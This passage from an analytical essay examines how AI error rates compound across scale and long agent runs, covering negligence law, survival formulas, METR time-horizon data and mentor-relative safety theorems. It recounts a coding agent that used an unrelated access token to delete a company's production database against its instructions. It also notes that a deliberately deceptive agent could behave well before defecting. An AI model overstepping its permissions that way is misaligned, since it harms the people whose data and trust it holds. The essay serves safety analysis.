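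One could describe much of this in the terms used above, as a harm *c* that depends on *N*. The distinction is still useful, because nobody can discover such a harm by examining actions one at a time. A test of a single camera will measure its misidentifications, but not the loss of anonymity. McKenna and Hartzog therefore say to "start with scale" and assess a technology as if it were already widespread. They add that this won't always favour more regulation, since people and institutions sometimes adapt to a common activity in ways that reduce its harm.

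Another legal scholar, Ohm (2018), in *Regulating at Scale*, criticises laws that treat a company twice as large as only twice as harmful. He suggests that people may feel a stronger need to prevent a small harm if it affects a million of one platform's billion users than if it affects ten of another's 10,000, although the rate is the same. This feeling alone doesn't answer the objection about benefits, because a hundred thousand of the smaller platforms would together harm as many people and serve as many users as the large one. If the large platform is worse, there must be a further reason, such as its power over regulators or a flaw that affects all its users at once.

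### Negligence: one act or the whole deployment

American negligence law has a well-known formula for deciding when people should have taken more care, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an injury without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*).

Applied to the claims system, the formula can give different answers for one decision and for a day's work, depending on the precaution:

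| Precaution | One decision | 10 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks each decision and catches every error | Costs $5, prevents $2 of harm | Costs $50 million, prevents $20 million |
| A single software fix halves the error rate | Costs $1 million, prevents $1 | Costs $1 million, prevents $10 million |

Checking every decision costs too much at either scale, because the cost grows as fast as the harm. The software fix would cost far more than it saves on one decision, but across the whole deployment it pays for itself in about two and a half hours. So scale changes whether a precaution is worthwhile when its cost grows more slowly than the harm it prevents. McKenna and Hartzog make the more general point that the result depends on how quickly each side of the comparison grows as the activity increases.

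In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin uses this reasoning to place more responsibility on developers. A developer can add features that help people understand a model's output for much less than it would cost every user to supervise the model without them. Developers can also often repair a deployed model remotely, without an expensive physical recall, so Htin thinks the law should expect them to fix known faults quickly.

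Selbst explains why courts may not consider the whole deployment. In a negligence case, the court decides whether a particular defendant behaved unreasonably. A doctor who sensibly relies on a tool that halves misdiagnoses has not been careless toward a patient it misdiagnoses. Selbst doesn't welcome this result, because it leaves the victim without compensation, and he suggests strict liability (which requires no proof of fault), broad insurance or advance regulation instead. He also notes that blaming the product is difficult, because if its error rate is twice what it should be, nobody can tell which half of the injuries a better product would have prevented.

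*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes that an algorithm be considered negligent if its injury rate, for instance per mile driven, is higher than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose people drive 90% of all miles and have four crashes per million miles, while AI systems drive the rest and have two. The combined rate is 3.8, so an AI system with a rate of 3.9 would fail despite being better than the human average. The standard would tighten as safer systems took over more of the driving. But it doesn't account for total exposure, so a fleet of a hundred cars and a fleet of a million would be held to the same rate.

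There may be no natural way to divide up conduct when judging whether it was negligent. In *Accidents and Aggregates*, Fennell imagines a cricket ball that leaves an unfenced ground seven feet ten inches up and kills a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and prevented $1,200 of expected accident costs, so the club seems negligent. But suppose a seven-foot fence would have cost $900 and prevented $1,190. The last foot would then cost $100 and prevent only $10, so a careful club would have stopped at seven feet, and the ball would still have gone over. An AI company could make a similar argument by dividing an expensive safety programme into parts and showing that the part relevant to a particular accident wasn't worth its cost.

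*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* questions whether courts should add up burdens and losses when they fall on different people. If a precaution would cost a million customers $5 each and prevent one injury worth $1 million, the $5 million total counts against it. Comparing one customer's $5 with the victim's $1 million strongly favours it. That comparison protects people who don't share the benefit, but taken to the extreme it would require almost any precaution whose cost could be spread over enough people.

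For someone deciding whether to deploy a system, the whole deployment is the right unit to assess, because one decision settles how the system will act in millions of cases. Assessing it as a whole also makes the formula easier to use. Hand cautioned that the formula's quantities are hard to estimate, as *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* notes, but an operator with millions of logged actions can estimate *P* much better than a court can from a single accident. Courts may still need to look at individual conduct when deciding who must compensate a victim.

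### What is left of the original argument

In the original argument, a system with a human error rate could make more errors in total than people would accept. According to the objection, they might be wrong to reject that total. A thousand errors a day can be acceptable if the benefits are large, the victims share in them or are compensated, and the errors are independent and few enough for someone to correct. If any of these conditions fails, a human error rate offers little reassurance, because people earned their reputation for reliability at volumes where the problem rarely arose.

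Even if all the conditions hold, matching a human is often too low a standard. The professional in the earlier example makes 11,000 decisions a year and an average of 1.1 serious errors. At $20,000 per error, the expected harm is $22,000 a year. Spending $1 million to halve that would be a waste, but an operator whose system makes 10 million such decisions a day would recover the money within a few hours. If the system's error rate is still no better than the professional's, the operator has probably neglected improvements well worth their cost.

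## How risk builds up in an agent that keeps running

Errors add up across many copies of a system acting at once, but a single agent that runs for a long time can also build up a large risk, even if it rarely makes a mistake. This matters most for irreversible errors. After the first one, it hardly matters how many more follow, so an operator needs to know how likely the agent is to get through a given period without making any.

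### The survival formula

Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of making an irreversible error at every step. It gets through the first step with probability 1 − *p*, and through the first two with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). After *T* steps:

survival probability = (1 − *p*)^*T* ≈ e^(−*pT*)

This is 1 minus the chance of at least one error, with the steps of one agent in place of the actions of many copies. At an error rate of one in a million per step, it gives:

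| Steps | Chance of no irreversible error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 10 million | 0.005% |

An agent that takes one step every five seconds reaches a million steps in 58 days and ten million in about 19 months. The professional from the earlier example, who makes 440,000 decisions in a career, would have a 64% chance of retiring without ever making such an error.

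If the rate is constant, an agent doesn't become safer by surviving longer. An agent that has already completed a million steps has the same 37% chance of getting through the next million as one that has just started. Its clean record is evidence that *p* is low, but it doesn't lower *p*.

People often credit the philosopher Bertrand Russell with saying, about nuclear deterrence, that you can reasonably expect someone to walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes, but not for two hundred years. The remark appears in Desmond Bagley's 1973 thriller *The Tightrope Men*, and people usually repeat it without citing anything Russell published, so the wording may not be his. The arithmetic holds whoever said it. Two hundred years contain about 10.5 million ten-minute periods, so a walker with a one-in-a-million chance of falling in each would have about a 1 in 37,000 chance of still being on the rope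 at the end.

Russell did publish a related argument in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). He compared nuclear brinkmanship to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He thought governments might play it a few times without disaster, but that eventually neither side would be willing to lose face. Here the danger grows with each round, whereas the tightrope walker's danger stays the same.

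### When the error rate changes

If the error rate at step *t* is *p*ₜ, the survival probability depends on the sum of the rates:

survival probability ≈ e^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_T))

If the sum grows without limit, the agent will almost certainly make an irreversible error eventually. If it stays below some finite number, the agent has a real chance of never making one.

| Error rate at step *t* | Survival after 1 million steps | After 10 million | In the very long run |
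|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1 in a million | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falls as 0.01/*t* | 87% | 85% | 0 |
| Falls as 0.01/*t*² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Starts at 1 in a million and rises by the same amount every million steps | 22% | Practically 0 | 0 |

A rate can fall when an agent learns from experience or its operator fixes faults. But the second row shows that a rate can fall forever without keeping the total risk bounded, because the sum of 0.01/*t* grows without limit. It grows so slowly that the chance of survival would take more than 10^29 steps to drop to 50%. The difference between the second and third rows is therefore decisive for theorems about agents that run forever, but an operator with a fixed period in mind can ignore it.

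A more practical worry is that the rate may stop falling. An agent might learn to avoid every familiar mistake and still have a one-in-a-million chance of meeting something unfamiliar and handling it disastrously. Once the rate stopped falling, the agent's chance of survival would decline as in the first row.

An agent's error rate can also rise as it runs, because conditions may drift away from those in which the operator tested it or small errors may accumulate. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a low error rate compounds when steps depend on each other, so agents that are reliable on short tasks almost always fail on long ones. For example, an agent that misreads a customer's name at step 3 may still be acting on that mistake hundreds of steps later.

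Recovery reduces this risk. Catching 99% of errors before the damage becomes permanent turns an error rate of one in a million steps into an irreversible error rate of one in 100 million. The chance of completing ten million steps without an irreversible error then rises from 0.005% to 90%.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends partly on its environment. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators checked every step of 2,620 agent runs. Agents that wrote software often didn't notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed the problem. Agents that operated a computer noticed their errors but had no such feedback and stayed stuck.

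### What task lengths show about AI agents

The best-known data on how agents handle longer tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and then has AI agents attempt them. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can run by itself.

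Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

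In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) argued that the survival formula could explain METR's early data. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that a task would take a person, its 50% horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all go right, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

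If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so reliability was somewhat harder to achieve than a constant rate implies. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

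In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter *k* to the exponential:

success rate on a task of length *t* = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale. Over the course of a task, the failure rate stays constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was below 1 for every model and typically about 0.6.

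A falling failure rate may sound reassuring, but for a given 50% horizon it means that more of the failures happen early, so short tasks are less reliable. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two curves give these limits:

| Required success rate | Longest task at a constant failure rate | Longest task if *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
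| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. Ord noted that the log-logistic gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and concluded that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

For people, *k* was about 0.37. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would predict 0.4% success. (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetic slip that understates the difference.) The people may have been better at correcting themselves. But the data also combined people of different ability, which makes the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant for each person.

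### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect on the data for AI agents. Suppose an agent's failure rate is 0.1% per minute on half of its tasks and 2% on the other half. On 100-minute tasks, it succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones, or 52% overall. On 200-minute tasks, it succeeds at 82% and 2%, or 42% overall. If every task had the same constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the overall success rate, from 52% to 27%. Someone who saw only the totals would therefore conclude that agents become less likely to fail the longer they run, even though the failure rate never changes within any task.

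Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem affects METR's curves in general. A curve that seems to show a falling failure rate could come from tasks in which the rate falls, stays constant or rises. Tasks of similar length can also vary widely in METR's data. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

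Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a 100-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 200-minute task (42% in the example above). If the rate rises during a task, succeeding twice at 100 minutes is more likely than succeeding once at 200.

Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs and found no model whose data clearly showed a falling rate. The older of two data releases pointed to a rate that does not fall for each of the five most capable models. The newer release was less clear. It pointed to the same result for three of five leading models when Zhao compared runs from different batches, but for none of ten when the analysis used only tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts.

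The test relies on assumptions that nobody can check with these data, such as that a long task behaves like a short one that keeps going. Difficulty may instead increase faster with task length for an AI agent than for a person. Still, the evidence gives an operator no good reason to assume that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs.

Other criticism concerns the human times on which METR's horizons depend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times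 could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the speed of improvement is more certain than the length of the horizons.

Even perfectly accurate time horizons would not show how often agents make irreversible errors. Most failures on METR's tasks are harmless, since an agent that can't finish a program hasn't damaged anything. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks. Such tests cannot come close to measuring an error rate of one in a million per step.

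### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task simple enough that poor planning or missing knowledge couldn't explain their failures. Each model received a list of common five-letter words paired with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

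Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of earlier turns, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models could handle a long record if it was correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

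Earlier mistakes did not make later ones more likely in models that reason at length before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Removing the earlier turns from the record helped models that didn't reason, which suggests that an operator can sometimes lower the error rate by starting a new session.

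Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 steps, the same rate as the professional in the earlier example. At that rate, it would have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error.

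Keeping a running total is an unforgiving task because one slip makes the final answer wrong and nothing in the environment reveals the mistake. Newer models are also much more capable. But 2026 studies that use more varied tasks still find that short tests are a poor guide to long runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs, reports that the ranking of models changed greatly between short and long tasks. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks, at 94.9%, but came fourth on very long ones, at 66.7%. Two other models that were about equal on short tasks were 20 percentage points apart on very long ones. Giving the agents a memory of earlier events never improved their reliability on long tasks, and made it worse for six of the ten models.

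Findings differ on how failures are distributed over time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that a constant reliability per step described success well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research in which failures clustered at a particular stage and coding agents showed measurable signs of strain before they failed. The pattern probably varies with the task. It matters to operators because a monitor may be able to stop an agent in time if failures come with a warning, but would have nothing to detect if they occurred randomly at a constant rate.

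### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that an unreliable model can be part of a very reliable system. The test task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

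GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. By itself, it would have made about 1,000 errors over the task's roughly one million moves, and its chance of making none would have been practically zero. The researchers had each copy of the model handle only one move, had several copies vote on each move, and threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. The system completed every move correctly.

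One system was designed for a 95% chance of success, which requires an error rate of about one in 20 million moves, some 20,000 times lower than that of the model it uses. How long such a system lasts depends on how often errors get past all the checks, so an operator can't work it out from the model's error rate alone.

The puzzle was unusually favourable. The researchers gave every copy of the model the correct strategy, and each move depended only on the current position of the disks. Errors were also mostly random, so several copies rarely made the same one, although one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

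In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested a similar method on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. Most moves were easy, but OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few, and voting can't correct an error that most of the voters make. The method still worked reasonably well with 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, but failed with more pieces. Splitting the work also prevented recovery, because each copy saw only the current position and couldn't tell that an earlier move had been wrong.

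Pushkin and Abbé had the model look several moves ahead whenever the copies disagreed, so that a bad move might cause a visible contradiction. With this change, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with up to 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves. So a method that can complete a million uniform steps may still fail within 200 if a few of them are hard for the model, and an average error rate per step would not distinguish the two cases.

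### Harm done before anyone can step in

The survival formula includes the number of steps an agent takes but not how quickly it takes them. Speed matters because people need time to notice an error and respond. If a fault makes every action wrong, the damage depends on how many actions the system takes before someone stops it. Suppose it takes ten minutes for someone to step in. A person who makes six decisions an hour would get one wrong in that time, while a system that acts once a second would get 600 wrong.

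The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, which shows how much damage a fast system can do. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm had left an unused function in the software that sent its orders to the market. When it installed new code incorrectly, some orders triggered the old function, and the software could no longer detect when it had filled an order. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent more than 4 million orders to the market, or about 1,500 a second, and traded more than 397 million shares.

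Staff had several chances to limit the damage. Compliance Week reports that an internal system sent 97 emails about a related error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them immediately. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, adds that the firm kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault. The firm had a risk-monitoring tool, but had not connected it to the trading software to stop orders automatically once they passed a set limit. If losses built up evenly, a stop after one minute would have prevented about 98% of them.

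An AI agent caused a much faster failure on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the failure in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He had been using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in a test environment. When the agent ran into a problem with login credentials, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single command. This erased the live database and its backups, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

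The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

PocketOS got all of its data back, according to Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Railway keeps separate copies in another location in case of disasters, and the backups that seemed to have vanished were only unavailable in its interface. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss, but by Railway's account the loss was temporary. Whether the deletion could be reversed depended on how Railway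 stored its backups, which the agent had not checked.

Crane and Railway disagree about some of the causes. Crane says the token was meant only for managing web addresses and that Railway offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process didn't make clear which one to choose. They agree that the programming interface deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it, whereas anyone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Railway (2026) has since added the same delay to the interface.

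Quick detection could have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss, because the loss built up order by order. It would not have helped PocketOS, where a single command did all the damage before any supervisor could have read, understood and stopped it. Whatever the agent's error rate, the 48-hour delay gives people far more time to respond than the nine seconds the PocketOS incident lasted.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had run one, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't always reliable, but this one fits the events, and it describes an error. An agent that knowingly destroyed the live data would be a different problem. The survival formula works for errors because they occur at a rate that an operator can try to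 estimate from past behaviour. An agent that deliberately misbehaves may act perfectly for ten million steps and then break its instructions at the first good opportunity, so its past behaviour would be little help in estimating the risk.

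## What a promise to do no worse than a mentor guarantees

The survival formula needs an estimated error rate. AI safety theorists have also tried to design agents whose behaviour they can prove something about before anyone runs them. In several of their results, an agent learns from a mentor, and a theorem limits how much worse than the mentor the agent can do. This is a *mentor-relative guarantee*, and it doesn't limit how badly the mentor or the agent does in absolute terms.

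Such theorems are the closest thing in theory to "no worse than a human". A proof that an agent is as safe as an expert nearly settles the matter for errors that no expert would ever make. But for errors that experts make occasionally, the proof is usually only as reassuring as the expert's own record would be over the same number of actions.

### Why a learning agent needs a mentor

A learning agent normally finds out what works by trying things, which is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent with two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and then it is too late to change.

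Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved something more general. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal eventually, in any environment that a computer could simulate, has to keep trying everything. It will therefore end up either destroyed or incapacitated, which means that it no longer has any way to destroy itself. (The proof assumes that the agent can't get nearly the maximum reward forever.)

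A mentor who already knows the dangers can do the exploring instead. But the agent's safety then depends on the mentor's.

### Planning for the worst case

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper has a list of *world-models*, each of which is a possible account of how the environment responds to actions. It weights the models by how credible they are and updates the weights as evidence comes in. At every step, it does the following:

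1. It takes the most credible models, in order, until they hold a set share of the total weight, such as 95%.
2. It calculates how much reward each possible plan would bring in each of these models, and judges the plan by the lowest figure. It then picks the plan with the highest such figure.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get.
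4. If the mentor's figure beats its own by more than a random margin, or if its own figure is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

The share in step 1, which Cohen and Hutter call β, sets how pessimistic the agent is. When β is 99.9%, the agent must also allow for far-fetched models, including some in which a harmless-looking action causes a catastrophe.

The two results described earlier are that this agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as its mentor and that it asks for help less and less often. Both describe the agent's behavior in the limit, as the number of steps grows, so neither rules out poor performance in the first ten million steps.

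The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent has driven its car into a river, the mentor could do no better with the sunken car, so the agent counts as performing at the mentor's level. Plaut and colleagues point out that several earlier guarantees, including this one, do not count past disasters against the agent. The result about reward therefore offers little protection against irreversible errors, and Cohen and Hutter prove a separate theorem about safety.

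### Events that have never happened

The safety theorem covers any kind of action that has never been taken in a certain kind of situation. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never take that kind of action in that kind of situation unless the mentor does so first.

For each event, the proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the imaginary world on its list, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent will then choose another plan or ask the mentor.

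Cohen and Hutter's bound can be written as:

chance that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/*w*

Here *w* is the weight the agent initially gives the imaginary world. If *w* is one in a million, a β of 95% gives no guarantee, because the right-hand side is far below zero. A 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.999999%. The designers can improve the guarantee by letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which should concentrate the weight on models close to the truth.

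This result is strong because the bound covers the agent's whole life, so the risk doesn't build up with every step as it does in the survival formula. The designers also need only a limit on how much computation it would take to recognise the event they are worried about, not a description of the event.

In a post introducing Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen wrote that it wasn't clear to him whether the agent would be useful at the level of pessimism the guarantee requires. Rohin Shah warned in a comment on the post that such an agent might end up always deferring to the mentor. The full design is also computationally intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

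### When the mentor makes mistakes

To apply the theorem to a catastrophe, Cohen and Hutter assume that "we trust the mentor not to cause this catastrophe". Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, likewise describes the result as covering a novel event "that a mentor would never cause". This assumption is reasonable for a plot to seize control of a data centre, but not for an error that good professionals make once in a million decisions.

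The mentor can still make an irreversible error while helping the agent. If the agent leaves 10,000 of its ten million decisions to a mentor who makes such an error once in a million actions, the mentor has about a 1% chance of making it. If the agent is pessimistic enough to avoid the error when acting alone, the total risk is only slightly above 1%. A mentor who made all ten million decisions would almost certainly make the error, so in this case the theorem guarantees much more safety than the mentor alone would provide.

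But the theorem does not limit the number of questions to 10,000. The total can still grow without limit even as the probability of asking falls towards zero, just as total risk can when an error rate falls as 0.01/*t*. A more pessimistic agent also asks more often.

The guarantee also stops covering an event once it has happened. Shah's example is a big red button, which the agent will probably never press unless it has seen the mentor press it. This limit hardly matters for an error that ends everything. But a mentor who handles payments will probably send one to the wrong account sooner or later, and after that the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will probably avoid the same mistake. The designers could treat "a second payment to the wrong account" as a new event that has never happened, and then a third, but each would require more pessimism.

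Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor has exactly zero probability of taking. This result doesn't limit how often the agent takes an action that the mentor takes even once in a million times.

They show with a simple example that the agent's frequencies can differ from the mentor's. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. That is an improvement, because the reward in the example reflects what the designers want. If it did not, the agent could come to favour something the mentor does only by mistake.

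Risky actions are harder to deal with than certain disasters, because a risky action, such as overtaking on a blind bend, usually ends well. Cohen's post notes that "taking an action with at least a given probability of causing a disaster" can count as an event. The designers could set that probability at 1 in 1,000, and a mentor who never took such a risk would set the agent a good example. But the agent could still take a risk just below 1 in 1,000 at every step, and its chance of avoiding disaster for 10,000 steps would be about 0.005%.

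The mentor's own ordinary driving would exceed a much lower threshold. Human driving causes about one death per 100 million miles, so an average mile is ten times as risky as a limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of death per mile would allow. The mentor would exceed that limit on the first trip, so exceeding it would no longer be unprecedented.

### Copying the mentor

An agent can try to act as the mentor would, rather than try to earn more reward than the mentor. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed such an agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where they call the mentor the demonstrator.

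The agent keeps several credible models of the demonstrator. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and asks the demonstrator the rest of the time. Suppose it has to approve or reject a claim, and three models put the chance that the demonstrator would approve it at 90%, 85% and 80%. The corresponding chances of rejection are 10%, 15% and 20%. The agent therefore approves 80% of the time, rejects 10% of the time, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 10% of the time. It asks more often when the models disagree more.

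The researchers tested the design on a toy problem in which the demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client who receives the wrong mix of recommendations leaves for good. The agent started with about half a million models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client ever left.

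That is one question in every 67 steps, but the agent only had a decision to make when a client wanted a recommendation, which happened in three-eighths of the steps, or about 12,300 per run. It therefore asked about roughly 4% of its decisions. The problem was also easier because the demonstrator's true policy was always among the agent's models. The theorems assume this too, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is often unrealistic.

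Their main safety result, Theorem 5, concerns any bad event that could occur within *t* steps. If *P* is its probability when the demonstrator acts the whole time, its probability when the agent acts is at most:

[*C* / (*L* − 3 ln ln(1 + e^(*L*/3)))]³

where *L* = ln(*C*³/27*P*) and *C*³ = *t*² × *A* × (24/*w* + 12)/α³. Here *A* is the number of possible actions, *w* is the weight that the agent gives the demonstrator's true policy at the start, and α sets how credible a model must be for the agent to keep it. A smaller α makes the agent more cautious. The bound leaves out cases in which the agent drops the true policy from its list, which happens with a probability of at most α/*w*.

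As *P* gets smaller, the bound falls towards zero, so events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator are also unlikely under the agent. But the bound is below 100% only if *P* is less than roughly e^(−*C*). With at least two actions, and with *w* and α no higher than 1, *C*³ is at least 72*t*². Over a million steps, *C* is then at least 41,600, so *P* has to be below about 1 in 10^18,000. The bound therefore gives no information about a mistake that a person makes once in a million decisions, or even once in the history of the universe.

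The bound is this weak partly because it covers every possible event, including ones that depend on a long series of actions, each slightly more likely than before. For single errors, the design leads to a much simpler limit. While the true policy is on the agent's list, the agent never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Suppose the demonstrator's error rate is at most *p* in every situation. The agent's own choices then add at most *p* errors per step on average, and each question adds at most another *p*:

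expected total ≤ *p* × (number of steps + expected number of questions)

With an error rate of one in a million, ten million steps and 100,000 questions, the expected total is at most 10.1 errors. The demonstrator would make up to 10 over the same number of steps. The agent copies the demonstrator faithfully, and its error rate per action is about as low, but not lower.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

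Plaut and colleagues address irreversible errors, which they call catastrophes. Before acting, their agent checks whether the mentor recommended the same action when asked about a sufficiently similar situation. If so, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor. This works if, as the researchers assume, an action that is safe in one situation is about equally safe in very similar ones.

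They measure the agent's safety by its *regret*, a term for how much worse it does than something else, in this case the mentor. At step *t*, let *μ*ₜ be the probability that the agent's action avoids catastrophe, given that none has occurred so far. Let *m*ₜ be the same probability for the action that the mentor would choose in that situation. Then:

regret = E[log(*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*_T) − log(*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_T)]

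Each product is the probability of surviving all *T* steps, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. An agent with zero regret is as likely to survive as the mentor. If the risks are the same in every run, an agent with a regret of 0.1 has e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of the mentor's chance of surviving.

Suppose the mentor causes a catastrophe once in a million steps. By the survival formula, the mentor has about a 0.005% chance of getting through ten million steps without a catastrophe. An agent with zero regret meets the target perfectly but has the same chance, so it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in that time.

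| Mentor's chance of catastrophe per step | Survival over 10 million steps, for the mentor or an agent with zero regret | Survival for an agent with a regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% | 82% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99% | 90% |

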